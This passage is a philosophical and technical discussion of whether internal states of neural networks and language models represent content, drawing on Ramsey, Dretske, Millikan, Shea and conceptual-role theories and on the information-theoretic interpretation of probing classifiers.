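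Agreement is relational in the same way, because the network has to match a verb to a subject. Egan can accept this, since her ecological component includes relations to the environment. In an exchange under her precis, she also accepts that scientists describe the abilities they study in terms of content, but says it does not follow that their explanations must do so. Rupert's argument therefore shows that a good explanation has to mention John. He and Egan disagree about whether it also has to mention a content about John.

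### Ramsey's job description

Egan asks what scientists gain by attributing content, while William Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, asks what a state must do to count as a representation. He calls this the job description challenge. If a biologist calls an organ a pump but says it works by absorbing a chemical, the explanation describes a sponge rather than a pump. Similarly, a theorist who calls a state a representation should be able to describe it doing something recognisably representational.

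Ramsey separates this challenge from the question of what gives a state its content. A compass needle carries information about north because its position depends on the Earth's magnetic field. But someone could understand this dependence without knowing that people use compasses to find their way. The compass functions as a representation because it informs its users. A state inside a brain or a network has no such user, so the theorist has to explain in some other way how it functions as a representation.

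Ramsey complains that theorists increasingly use "representation" to mean little more than an "inner" or "causally relevant" state. He quotes the psychologist Herbert Roitblat, who defined a representation as any internal change caused by experience, which makes it trivial that animals have them. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed that one thing designates another, relative to a process, if the process takes the first as input and then behaves in a way that depends on the second. Ramsey points out that a beer would then designate his dinner, because his digestion takes in the beer and behaves differently depending on what he has eaten.

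Theorists can define technical terms as they like, but calling something a representation doesn't make it function as one. Ramsey illustrates this with an imaginary theory on which "representations" cause most diseases, where the word turns out to refer to viruses and bacteria. The viruses and bacteria explain a great deal in this theory, but not by representing anything. People also expect certain things of representations, such as that they can be false and that their falsity can explain mistakes. A theorist who redefines the word may keep these expectations without showing that they still apply.

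Ramsey asks whether describing a state as a representation has some explanatory benefit, and admits that answering this takes judgement. It is not enough that someone could describe the state this way, since one could also describe a rock as believing that it ought to stay still. Requiring that scientists could not manage without the description would be too strict, because physics can in principle describe any physical system without mentioning content.

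Ramsey himself concludes that representation mostly has a real explanatory role in older theories that treat the mind as a symbol-manipulating program, and mostly lacks one in newer theories, including those based on artificial neural networks. He thinks many of the states that these newer theories call representations are mere causal relays, which respond to one thing and bring about another. The unit *h*1 fits this description. He is more favourable to states that work like parts of a map, and his argument does not rule out finding such states in a network.

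The complaint is still current. In a discussion that Middlebrooks (2025) hosted, the philosopher Luis Favela asked whether neuroscientists even know what they mean by representation.

Egan responds to Ramsey's challenge partly by rejecting it. She agrees that representations should not turn out to be mere causal relays, but thinks any successful explanation of the mind will make them look that way. Biochemistry explained life by chemical processes, without the vital force people had once believed in. Similarly, if scientists explain representation in terms of something more basic, the word "representation" will at some point drop out of the explanation. A gloss then connects the result with the phenomenon as people ordinarily think of it. In *Defending Representation Realism*, Ramsey (2021) argues that deflationary views like this one either misdescribe what scientists do or amount to ordinary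 realism or the view that there are no representations.

Rupert defends the idea that states which merely detect things can be representations. He argues that they are not ruled out just because their ingredients are common. Electrostatic forces act everywhere, including in the copying of DNA, yet nobody concludes from this that molecular biology has no genuine concepts of its own. But Rupert recognises that this does not answer Ramsey's main worry, that detectors in the mind do the same job as detectors in systems that represent nothing.

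Rupert sets conditions specifically for mental representations. The state must belong to a system whose parts together produce intelligent behaviour. It must help guide behaviour towards the very thing it tracks. Its role must also depend on distinctively cognitive processes. One of his examples of such a process is backpropagation, which is also the standard procedure for training artificial neural networks.

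The toy network doesn't meet these conditions, because it does only one thing and nobody trained it. A large language model is a better candidate, because Rupert's list of intelligent behaviour includes using language and producing proofs. A unit in such a model could therefore count as a mental representation while *h*1 does not, even if both only passed on whether a noun was singular or plural. Similarly, a flap of tissue is a valve only because of the heart around it. But we can say what a valve does for a heart, and Ramsey could still ask for an equally clear account of what the unit does by representing something.

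### A checklist for substantial claims

These disputes yield four requirements that a substantial claim has to meet and a modest attribution does not:

| Requirement | Question to ask | A case that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Definite content | Does the state have one content, rather than several that fit the facts equally well? | *h*1 = +1, if nothing favours "the subject is plural" over "the verb should be plural" |
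| Correctness conditions | Could the state occur when its content was false? | The tense flag *f*, since neither value is a mistake |
| Independence from interpreters | Would the state have this content if nobody had assigned it? | Ramsey's example of driftwood that happens to form a map, on a beach that nobody visits |
| Explanatory work | Does the content explain anything that the causes and correlations leave unexplained? | The viruses that Ramsey's imaginary theorist calls representations |

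Correctness conditions depend on definite content. If nothing settles whether a frog's brain state means "fly" or "small dark moving thing", nothing settles whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

Anyone can meet these two requirements by stipulation. If a researcher declares that *h*1 = +1 means "the subject is plural", the unit is wrong whenever noise flips it to +1 on a singular subject. The requirements of independence and explanatory work are harder to meet. Egan thinks everyday content never meets them, because the theory proper already explains what the system does. Orlandi thinks a realist can reply that the theory proper doesn't explain why interpreting the states one way rather than another predicts the system's behaviour so well.

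## What could give an internal state one definite content?

If some fact makes *h*1 = +1 mean "the subject is plural" rather than anything else, that fact can't itself involve meaning, or the explanation would be circular. Philosophers have looked for such a fact in a state's causes, its history, what explains the system's successes, and the state's relations to other states. They mostly had animals and people in mind, but researchers could look for each kind of fact in a trained network.

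### Causes and the disjunction problem

Causal theories of content start from covariation. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* (Wallis, 2012) compares several versions. The philosopher Robert Cummins formulated one in which a state represents cats if the system enters it when, only when and because a cat is present. An early version by Fred Dretske requires the probability that a cat is present, given the state, to be exactly 1.

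Causal theories fit the way neuroscientists investigate perception. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, for example, recorded from cells in the visual cortex to find out which properties of a scene made each cell active. Causal theories also allow a state to have its content regardless of what else the system believes. Jerry Fodor, who called this "punctate content", pointed out that Aristotle thought about the same stars as we do, although he believed that they turned around the Earth on glassy spheres. A causal link to the stars would explain how he could think about them despite that false belief.

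Fodor also raised the best-known difficulty for such theories. In the version that Landau and Keren give, dogs normally cause a certain brain state, but in poor light a horse causes it too. The natural description is that the person has mistaken a horse for a dog. Suppose that the state has occurred a hundred times, 97 times because of a dog and three times because of a horse at dusk. Then

P(dog | state) = 0.97

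P(dog or horse at dusk | state) = 1

By Dretske's condition, the state represents "dog or horse at dusk", and it was right all hundred times. Relaxing the condition to 0.95 would allow "dog" but would not exclude the longer description, which still fits better. This is the disjunction problem, in which a theorist can add the cause of any apparent mistake to the content, so that the state never misrepresents anything. The causal chain raises a similar problem, because the state covaries with the light that the dog reflects and with the image on the retina as well as with the dog.

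One common reply is that the state gets its content under ideal conditions, such as good light and a short distance, when only dogs cause it, and keeps that content at dusk, when it can be false. Wallis objects that nobody can say which conditions are ideal without already knowing the content. Even in good light, some striped patterns make one patch of purple look much darker than an identical patch. This happens because the visual system pools signals from neighbouring cells in the retina, which usually reduces error. The eyes are working normally, so the only obvious reason to call these conditions less than ideal is that the judgement is wrong. Wallis adds that physicists idealise differently. They stop applying the ideal gas law when the pressure gets too high, whereas the causal theorist needs the content from ideal conditions to apply at dusk, when those conditions do not hold.

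Fodor later answered that horses cause the state only because dogs do, while dogs would cause it even if horses never did. This explains why the state is mistaken when a horse causes it, but it handles the retinal image less well. Dogs cause the state only because certain retinal images do, so the same test seems to imply that the state represents those images rather than dogs.

The relevant facts about a trained network are which inputs produce a given activation. Researchers can establish these facts more thoroughly than they could for any brain, because they can run as many inputs as they like. But more inputs will not solve the disjunction problem. If a direction responds to dogs and to one photograph of a fox, the complete record of its responses fits "dog, or fox photographed like this" better than "dog".

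### History and function

Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on its function, which they usually explain by history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping it, and a failing heart still has that function. Similarly, if a state has the function of indicating dogs, it keeps that function even when it fails to indicate them, so these theories allow for error.

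Dretske took this route in his later work. As Rupert explains it, Dretske held that a state can't indicate something falsely, so a unit that responds to cows and sometimes to horses indicates only "cow or horse". Learning then gives the unit a narrower content. Suppose someone fetches a milking stool whenever the unit is active. The stool is useful when there is a cow but not when there is a horse, and its usefulness with cows strengthens the connection between the unit and the action. Because the connection exists thanks to the cows, the unit acquires the function of indicating cows, and if it still responds to horses, those responses are errors.

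Dretske also wanted content to explain behaviour. He accepted that the immediate cause of a movement is a neural state's physical properties alone, just as an opera singer's voice can break a glass whatever the words mean. But he argued that the unit's link with cows explains why the unit came to be connected to fetching a stool rather than a saddle.

Ruth Millikan focuses on a state's consumers, the later processes that use it. On her view, a state's content is the condition that must hold for those processes to succeed in the way that explains why they exist. When a frog snaps at a dark speck, its digestion benefits only if the speck is food, so food is the obvious candidate for the state's content. A state doesn't have to be right very often to have its content. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that prey animals may regularly treat harmless things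 as predators, because a false alarm harms them much less than a miss.

The standard objection to historical theories is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. Swampman would talk and act like that person, but he has no evolutionary or personal history. On a strictly historical theory, none of his internal states is about anything, which many people find hard to believe. Nicholas Shea accepts part of this conclusion. According to Landau and Keren, Shea thinks Swampman's states would have no settled content at first but would acquire it as Swampman dealt with his surroundings and learned from feedback.

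The case is easy to adapt to neural networks, whose weights are only numbers. Imagine that a random number generator happens to produce the same weights as a trained model. The two models would have the same activations and outputs for every input, so no probe or intervention could tell them apart. But on a historical theory, only the trained model would represent anything when someone first ran them. Anyone who accepts such a theory therefore has to study how a network was trained, as well as what it does now, to determine what it represents.

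The facts to look for are in gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the network's error. Nobody trained the toy network, but suppose that training had set the factor by which it multiplies *h*1. Call this factor *w*, so that *y* = *w* × *h*1, and let *t* be +1 if the next word in the training text is a plural verb and −1 if it is a singular one. With the usual measure of error, each example changes the weight by

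Δ*w* = η × *p* × *t* × *h*1

Here η is a small fixed step size and *p* is the probability the network currently gives to the wrong verb. In correct English the verb matches the subject, and *h*1 also matches the subject, so *t* × *h*1 is always +1. The weight grows from zero, and training stops when it reaches 2.

This history supports the view that *h*1 represents the number of the subject rather than that of the nearest noun. In "The key to the cabinets is", the two nouns differ in number, and the weight grows because *h*1 matches "key". If *h*1 had matched "cabinets", the weight would have shrunk. Such sentences play the same role as the horses in Dretske's example. The result also holds with some noise. If random errors flipped *h*1 in 2% of sentences, the probability of a plural subject given *h*1 = +1 would be 0.98, which fails Dretske's early condition. The weight would still have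 grown because *h*1 usually matched the subject, and the flipped cases would count as errors.

### Shea on explaining success

Shea keeps the idea that functions come from history but relies less on evolution. The philosopher Iwan Williams explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) that, on Shea's account, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to keep the behaviour going. They may have done so through natural selection, by keeping an individual organism alive, or through learning from feedback. A frog snaps at small black flying things because these have tended to be nutritious, so it fails at its task if it catches one that is not nutritious.

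The outcome must also be robust, meaning that the system achieves it in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A constantly shaking ball will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but it does not adjust its behaviour to anything, so Shea sees no need to explain it by representations. Shea argues that robustness and history go together because the processes that preserve behaviour tend to favour robust outcomes, and that a good way for a system to achieve these is to compute with internal states that are suitably related to the world.

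A state's content depends on which of its relations to the world explains the system's success. One such relation is correlation, but a state may correlate with many things. Shea chooses the correlation that plays an "unmediated" role in the explanation, meaning that it does not contribute only through another correlation.

The other kind is structural correspondence. A set of internal states corresponds to a set of things if there is a way of pairing them up, *f*, such that

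*a* and *b* stand in relation *R* if and only if *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) stand in relation *S*

where *R* is a relation between internal states and *S* is a relation between things in the world. Place cells in a rat's brain are the standard example. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other strongly, and in some models of route planning the brain uses these connections to find a short path before the rat moves.

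Structural correspondences are easy to find, because a theorist who can choose *R*, *S* and *f* freely can match almost any two sets. Williams therefore adds two requirements. First, later processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relation. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to mirror some relation in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Second, the system must succeed because of the match. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids would have nothing to do with the frog's catching flies.

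Whether a network is causally sensitive to a relation between activations depends on its design. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory points out that transformers contain attention heads, which compare activations by measuring how closely they align. A relation between two activations can therefore affect what the network does next. Mallory says that older recurrent networks, by contrast, compress the preceding text into a single activation and have no operation for comparing activations. The same geometrical relation could then help to represent something in a transformer but have no effect on what a recurrent network does.

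Egan objects that Shea's account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* relies on theorists' interests, and Shea (2019) answers her in his replies to reviewers. His broader position is that what counts as success depends on functions produced by natural selection or learning, and so is independent of anyone's interests. More than one correlation may still explain that success.

Applying this theory to a trained network requires several kinds of evidence. The training record shows which outputs the feedback favoured. Measuring activations shows which correlations and structural correspondences exist, and studying the later layers shows which of these the network uses.

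### Can training on text reach the world?

Everything that *h*1 might represent is a fact about grammar. Large language models raise the further question of whether training on text can give any internal state content about something other than text. Stevan Harnad posed an earlier version in 1990, asking whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the problem in 2020. They imagined an intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns from the messages to imitate one of the islanders, but could not pick out a coconut. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

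Coelho Mollo and Millière set understanding aside and ask only whether a model's internal states and outputs can be about the world without anyone interpreting them that way. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions. The states must carry information about the world through suitable causal links, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

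They think that the causal links can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others, but their thoughts are still about it. A model trained on what people write is one more link in the same chain. Williams sees a serious obstacle here, because people constantly talk about things that are absent, past, future or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

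For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are what it is supposed to achieve by predicting it. A model succeeds at prediction by matching text. But developers often train chatbots further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank the model's answers by criteria such as truthfulness, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so internal states that help to produce true answers could acquire functions that concern the world.

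More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains such as games. Othello-GPT, a model trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal state that tracks the position on the board. Tracking the position may be the simplest way to predict the next legal move.

Williams argues that the first stage of training sets a model the task of producing likely text, whereas human feedback can set it the task of giving true answers. In an invented example, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news, and nobody retrains the model. When someone asks for the capital, the model still answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to give true answers, but succeeded if its task is to produce the most likely next token, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

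The example also raises a difficulty about human feedback, because raters who had not heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw" too. The feedback favours answers that the raters believe, and these are true only to the extent that the raters are well informed. This is the disjunction problem again, with "true" and "believed by raters" as the rival descriptions. A defender could reply that raters' beliefs usually follow the facts, and that this is why the training works. But a training history would separate the two descriptions only if it included cases in which raters were wrong and something else corrected the model.

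Robots may provide such cases. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models that learn from images, language and movements together, some of whose internal states persist because they help the robot bring about the right result in the world. But they do not think cameras and bodies are enough, or that a system needs them. In the paper's 2023 version, they illustrate the first point with an imaginary implant that records everything a person senses and does. A network that learned to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have far richer data than a language model, but it would still be predicting records that other agents had produced.

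Even a model trained only to predict text might use facts about the world to do so. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could work out the real capital and then choose a plausible mistake. Williams suggests testing this by adjusting the activations in one layer to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and separately to match the statistics of the words more closely. The relations and the statistics can differ, since "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". If the model relies on the real relations, the first adjustment should help it more.

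Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They trained probes to read a city's coordinates from the activations of two language models, then shifted the activations away from the correct coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams argues that because these models had learned only to predict text, the researchers should have measured success by how probable the answers were, not by whether they were true. Williams also points out that they did not test the rival explanation that the models rely on patterns of words.

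### Relations among states

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that meaning comes largely from how a system's internal states relate to each other. Conceptual-role theories like this one reject an assumption behind the octopus example, that words and thoughts get their meaning from a link to objects. Most people understand *f* = *ma* because they know how force, mass and acceleration are connected, even though they can say little about what force or mass ultimately is. Similarly, something is a postage stamp because of its connection with paying, letters and delivery, even if it is made of glass, is too small to see or exists only online.

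The relevant facts in a network are relations among activations, and evidence suggests that models trained on text get some of these relations right. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which the activations for colour words reproduced some of the geometry of colour. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a few colour words with their numerical codes, and it could then give suitable codes for other colour words.

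Conceptual-role theories and teleosemantics disagree about what counts as evidence of a model's content. Piantadosi and Hill say that nobody can tell what a model means from its training data or objective, because these may not reveal how its internal states are related. For a teleosemanticist, the objective is some of the best evidence. The theories also disagree about Swampman and the model whose weights came from a random number generator. On a conceptual-role theory, both can have contents from the start because they already have the right internal relations.

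Relations alone, however, may leave contents undecided. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means AND only if it interacts with the symbols for true and false in the right way. Suppose that a network has two states, *a* and *b*, and an operation that combines them as follows:

| | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* | *b* | *b* |

Suppose an operation on two internal states, *a* and *b*, gives *a* when both inputs are *a*, and *b* otherwise. The operation is AND if *a* means "true" and *b* means "false", but OR if the meanings are swapped. Both readings fit the pattern, so something else has to decide between them, such as which state leads the system to assert a sentence. A defender of the view that a state's role fixes its content can count this as part of the role, but the role then includes connections to behaviour as well as relations among internal states.

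Another difficulty is that if the content of "star" depends on everything a person connects with it, Aristotle and a modern astronomer have different concepts and may not be disagreeing. In a network, any further training that altered the relations among activations would also alter their contents. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that meaning comes in degrees. People's concept of water became richer when they learned that water is H2O, but it was not meaningless before. Piantadosi and Hill also allow reference to be one part of a concept's role when reference matters. This is plausible for concepts, but it makes the theory less suited to giving a single activation one definite content.

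### One unit, two contents

All four approaches can explain why *h*1 is about the subject rather than the nearest noun. It is much harder to choose between "the subject is plural" and "a plural verb is due":

| Theory | Relevant facts about *h*1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A plural subject causes *h*1 = +1 before any verb appears | Favours the subject, but the word form "keys" fits as well |
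| Teleosemantic | The weight grew because *h*1 matched both the subject and the next verb | Undecided if the training text has no errors |
| Shea's | Both correlations help to explain why the network chooses the right verb | Undecided unless one of them explains success only through the other |
| Conceptual-role | The state follows from a plural subject and leads to a plural verb | Undecided, because both contents would have this role |

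In Dretske's example, learning could separate cows from horses because sometimes only one of them was present. In correct English, a plural subject and a plural verb always occur together, so learning from correct English alone could not separate them in this way.

Real text contains mistakes, such as "The key to the cabinets are". The subject is singular, so *h*1 = −1, but the next verb is plural, so *t* = +1. Their product is −1 and the weight shrinks, as if *h*1 were a failed prediction of the verb, even though the unit matched the subject correctly. Which content this training history supports depends on the theory of function one accepts. Someone who follows Millikan might conclude that the content concerns the verb, because the network's output is successful by the standard of training only if it matches the next verb. Someone who follows Dretske might still choose the subject, because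 *h*1 indicates the subject perfectly and the next verb only most of the time.

Another possibility is that the unit has both contents. Millikan argues that some simple states both describe a situation and direct a response. A state with the contents "the subject is plural" and "use a plural verb" would be an example. There would then be no need to choose between the two contents, but a noisy flip of *h*1 would be both a false description and a bad instruction.

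A larger network could provide evidence that the toy network lacks. A plural subject requires a plural verb, but it also makes "themselves" the right word later in the sentence and "they" a likely word in the next one. If a single direction influenced all of these, "a plural verb is due" would explain only part of what it does, whereas that reading would better fit a direction that influenced only verbs. Until someone tests the direction that Schiffman found for verb choice on pronouns, it could be read as either "the subject is plural" or "a plural verb is due".

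The best description of a state's content may also be an unfamiliar one. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of language models may be partly or wholly "alien", because training selects for different things than evolution and human learning do. For example, a direction could track a mixture of grammatical number, distance to the verb and text style that is useful for prediction but has no name in English. "The subject is plural" and "a plural verb is due" would then both be approximations of its content.

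## What does a successful probe show?

Researchers must choose a property and label examples of it before they can train a probe, so a probe can only test for covariation with a property someone has already thought of. If a direction in a network tracked a mixture of properties with no name in English, no probe would reveal this.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether layer 12 of a language model carries information about the grammatical number of subjects. They collect sentences, label each subject as singular or plural, run the sentences through the model and record the layer's activation *h* for each one. They then train a separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from *h*. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe has the form

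probabilities = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Training adjusts the numbers in *W* and *b*, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. More powerful probes, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), have one or more hidden layers of their own.

The researchers train the probe to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. The value of −log₂ *q* is 0 bits when *q* is 1, 1 bit when *q* is ½, and 6.6 bits when *q* is 1%. The researchers then test the probe on sentences left out of its training. Harding calls a probe successful if its average loss on these sentences is below a chosen threshold. Many studies report accuracy instead.

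### From loss to information

The loss has a direct link to information theory. The entropy *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about a property *Z* before anyone looks at the activation, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

In the toy network, singular and plural are equally common, so *N* and *C* each have an entropy of 1 bit. The idle unit *h*2 always equals *C*, which leaves no uncertainty about *C* and gives 1 bit of information. It equals *N* in 90% of sentences, so

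*H*(*N* | *h*2) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

and the information about *N* is about 0.53 bits. From *h*2 alone, a probe can therefore predict the nearest noun's number perfectly and the subject's number with 90% accuracy.

For a real network, nobody knows the true probabilities *p*(*Z* | *h*). A probe supplies estimates *q*(*Z* | *h*), and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show how its expected loss splits into two parts:

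E[−log *q*(*Z* | *h*)] = E[−log *p*(*Z* | *h*)] + E[log (*p*(*Z* | *h*) / *q*(*Z* | *h*))]

The first part is *H*(*Z* | *h*). The second is the average penalty for estimates that differ from the true probabilities, and it is never negative. The expected loss is therefore at least *H*(*Z* | *h*), which means that

*I*(*Z*; *h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − expected loss

For example, suppose a probe predicts *N* from *h*2 and is always 99% confident. It is right 90% of the time, but its loss is about 0.68 bits, so it guarantees only that *h*2 carries at least 0.32 bits of information about *N*. A probe with the same accuracy that is always 90% confident guarantees the full 0.53 bits. A low loss shows that the information is there, but a high loss doesn't show that it is missing, because the probe may just be bad.

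Harding bases one of three criteria for representation on this bound. Under this Information criterion, a pattern of activations represents a property only if it bears information about that property. Harding counts the criterion as satisfied if and only if researchers can find a successful probe. The other two criteria concern use and the possibility of misrepresentation.

The criterion applies to the whole pattern of activations across a task. A single activation does not vary, so it has no mutual information with anything. It is informative only relative to a way of decoding it, and Harding measures how informative it is by how certain a given probe's prediction is, whether or not the prediction is right. In both "The keys to the cabinets" and "The key to the cabinets", *h*2 is +1, so a probe gives a 90% probability that the subject is plural. By Harding's measure, the two activations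 are equally informative about the subject, although the probe is wrong about the second phrase.

Harding adds that success on unseen inputs is evidence of an exploitable correlation rather than a coincidence in the training examples. This makes the criterion stricter than it may look, but *h*2 still meets it for *C*, and also for *N* if the threshold is lenient enough.

### Why later layers cannot add information

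Each layer computes its activation from the one before, so it has no other source of information about the input. If *h′* is any function of *h*, then

*I*(*Z*; *h′*) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *h*)

By the data-processing inequality, activations computed from a sentence can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT's activations contain exactly as much, because two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from them. A perfect probe would therefore show how far English sentences determine their own grammar, without showing anything about BERT.

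Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that real probes can miss information present in a network's activations. They estimated how much uncertainty about a word's part of speech remains given BERT's activations, and compared this with fastText, which assigns each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and to 0.39 with fastText. But BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages tested. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. BERT's activations identify the word, so they contain all the information that fastText's numbers do, but the probes failed to extract it all from a limited amount of data. Most probing studies therefore measure how easy a property is to decode, which is also what Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying.

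An extra layer in the toy network can make a property easier to decode while losing information. Let *M* be whether the two nouns agree in number. They do in 90% of sentences, so *M* has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Now add two units:

*u*1 = max(0, *h*1 − *h*2) and *u*2 = max(0, *h*2 − *h*1)

Both new units are 0 when the nouns agree, and one of them is 2 when the nouns differ. A linear probe can read *M* from their sum, but not from *h*1 and *h*2. Agreement means that *h*1 and *h*2 are both +1 or both −1, so the evidence for any nonzero weight cancels out. After training, the probe on *h*1 and *h*2 gives both units zero weight and assigns "agree" a probability of 90% for every sentence. It is 90% accurate without extracting any information from the units.

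| Activation | Information about *M* | What a linear probe can extract about *M* | Information about *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*1 and *h*2 | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| *u*1 and *u*2 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.1 bits |

The new layer discards most of the information about the subject, because both units are 0 in 90% of sentences whether the subject is singular or plural.

### Usable information and linear probes

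The third column of the table is an example of usable information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They first choose a family *V* of predictors, such as all linear ones. *H*ᵥ(*Z*) is the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can achieve without seeing the activation, and *H*ᵥ(*Z* | *h*) is the lowest it can achieve with the activation. The usable information is

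*I*ᵥ(*h* → *Z*) = *H*ᵥ(*Z*) − *H*ᵥ(*Z* | *h*)

If the family includes every possible predictor, this equals the mutual information. With a smaller family it can be much lower. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the original text. Someone who can't break the code can use very little of that information until the message is decrypted.

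Xu and colleagues say that usable information violates the data-processing inequality, since processing can increase it. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that the inequality concerns total information, which does not increase when a transformation makes information more usable.

Usable information depends on the choice of probe family, so researchers who use linear probes need a reason for that choice. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) offers one for transformers. Some steps in a transformer are linear, including the final one that scores possible next tokens and the one that attention heads use to pass information between positions. The paper proves that if a linear step reads a feature, the relevant part of the activation must lie in the same direction, or set of directions, in every context, so a linear probe could find it.

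The theorem covers only features that a linear step can decode, because Saurez and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of these features. Transformers also have nonlinear steps, which could use a property that isn't linearly decodable. In an experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained a small transformer to divide numbers in modular arithmetic, where counting starts again from zero after 96, and replaced its linear output step with a nonlinear one. The network was right on about 95% of new examples, but a linear probe trained on the same hidden states was right on only about 20%. In some other runs, the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded as well.

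This network uses information that a linear probe mostly fails to find, so it is the reverse of the toy network with its idle unit.

### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A powerful probe may score well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also made a control task by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags. If "cabinet" received the tag for a verb, it kept that tag wherever it occurred. These tags follow no grammatical pattern, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

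| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real task alone, the three probes look equally good. But the large MLP can also learn almost any arbitrary assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that the activations are organised by part of speech. The MLP also often labelled words such as "Systems" in company names as plural proper nouns instead of singular ones. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it found separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a name, and combined them itself.

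Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, and that this helps it predict the part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues object that preferring selective probes means preferring probes that are bad at memorising, even though memory is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the control task. Random tags still depend on which word is present, and activations contain that information. The paper's own method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although another experiment in the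 paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that also accounts for the probe's complexity, so a property counts as better encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

All of these measures concern the relation between the probe and the activations. A probe can read *C* from *h*2 with a single weight, which is too few to memorise words, so it would pass any of these tests even though the network doesn't use *h*2.

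### Decoding what a network does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether trained networks contain information that their task doesn't require. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They took a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs and selected the 102,452 in which both sentences had singular subjects. A network trained on these pairs never saw a plural subject, so distinguishing singular from plural subjects couldn't help it do the task. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

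They then probed both networks for whether the subject was singular or plural, which a guess would get right half the time. In one design, a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence, the probe was 78.8% accurate on the network trained only on singular subjects and 79.5% accurate on the comparison network. In the same test for tense, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the network trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% accurate on the comparison network. The probe can't have got these results by memorising words, because the words that showed number or tense in its training sentences did not appear in its test sentences.

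Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with. An earlier system had learned these vectors from other text, and they already reflected number and tense. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy for subject number fell to about 69%, but it was still almost the same for both networks (69.1% with singular subjects only and 68.5% for the comparison).

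A further experiment removed grammar altogether. The network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter *c* at a random later position in half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect *c* well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may keep information that the task doesn't require.

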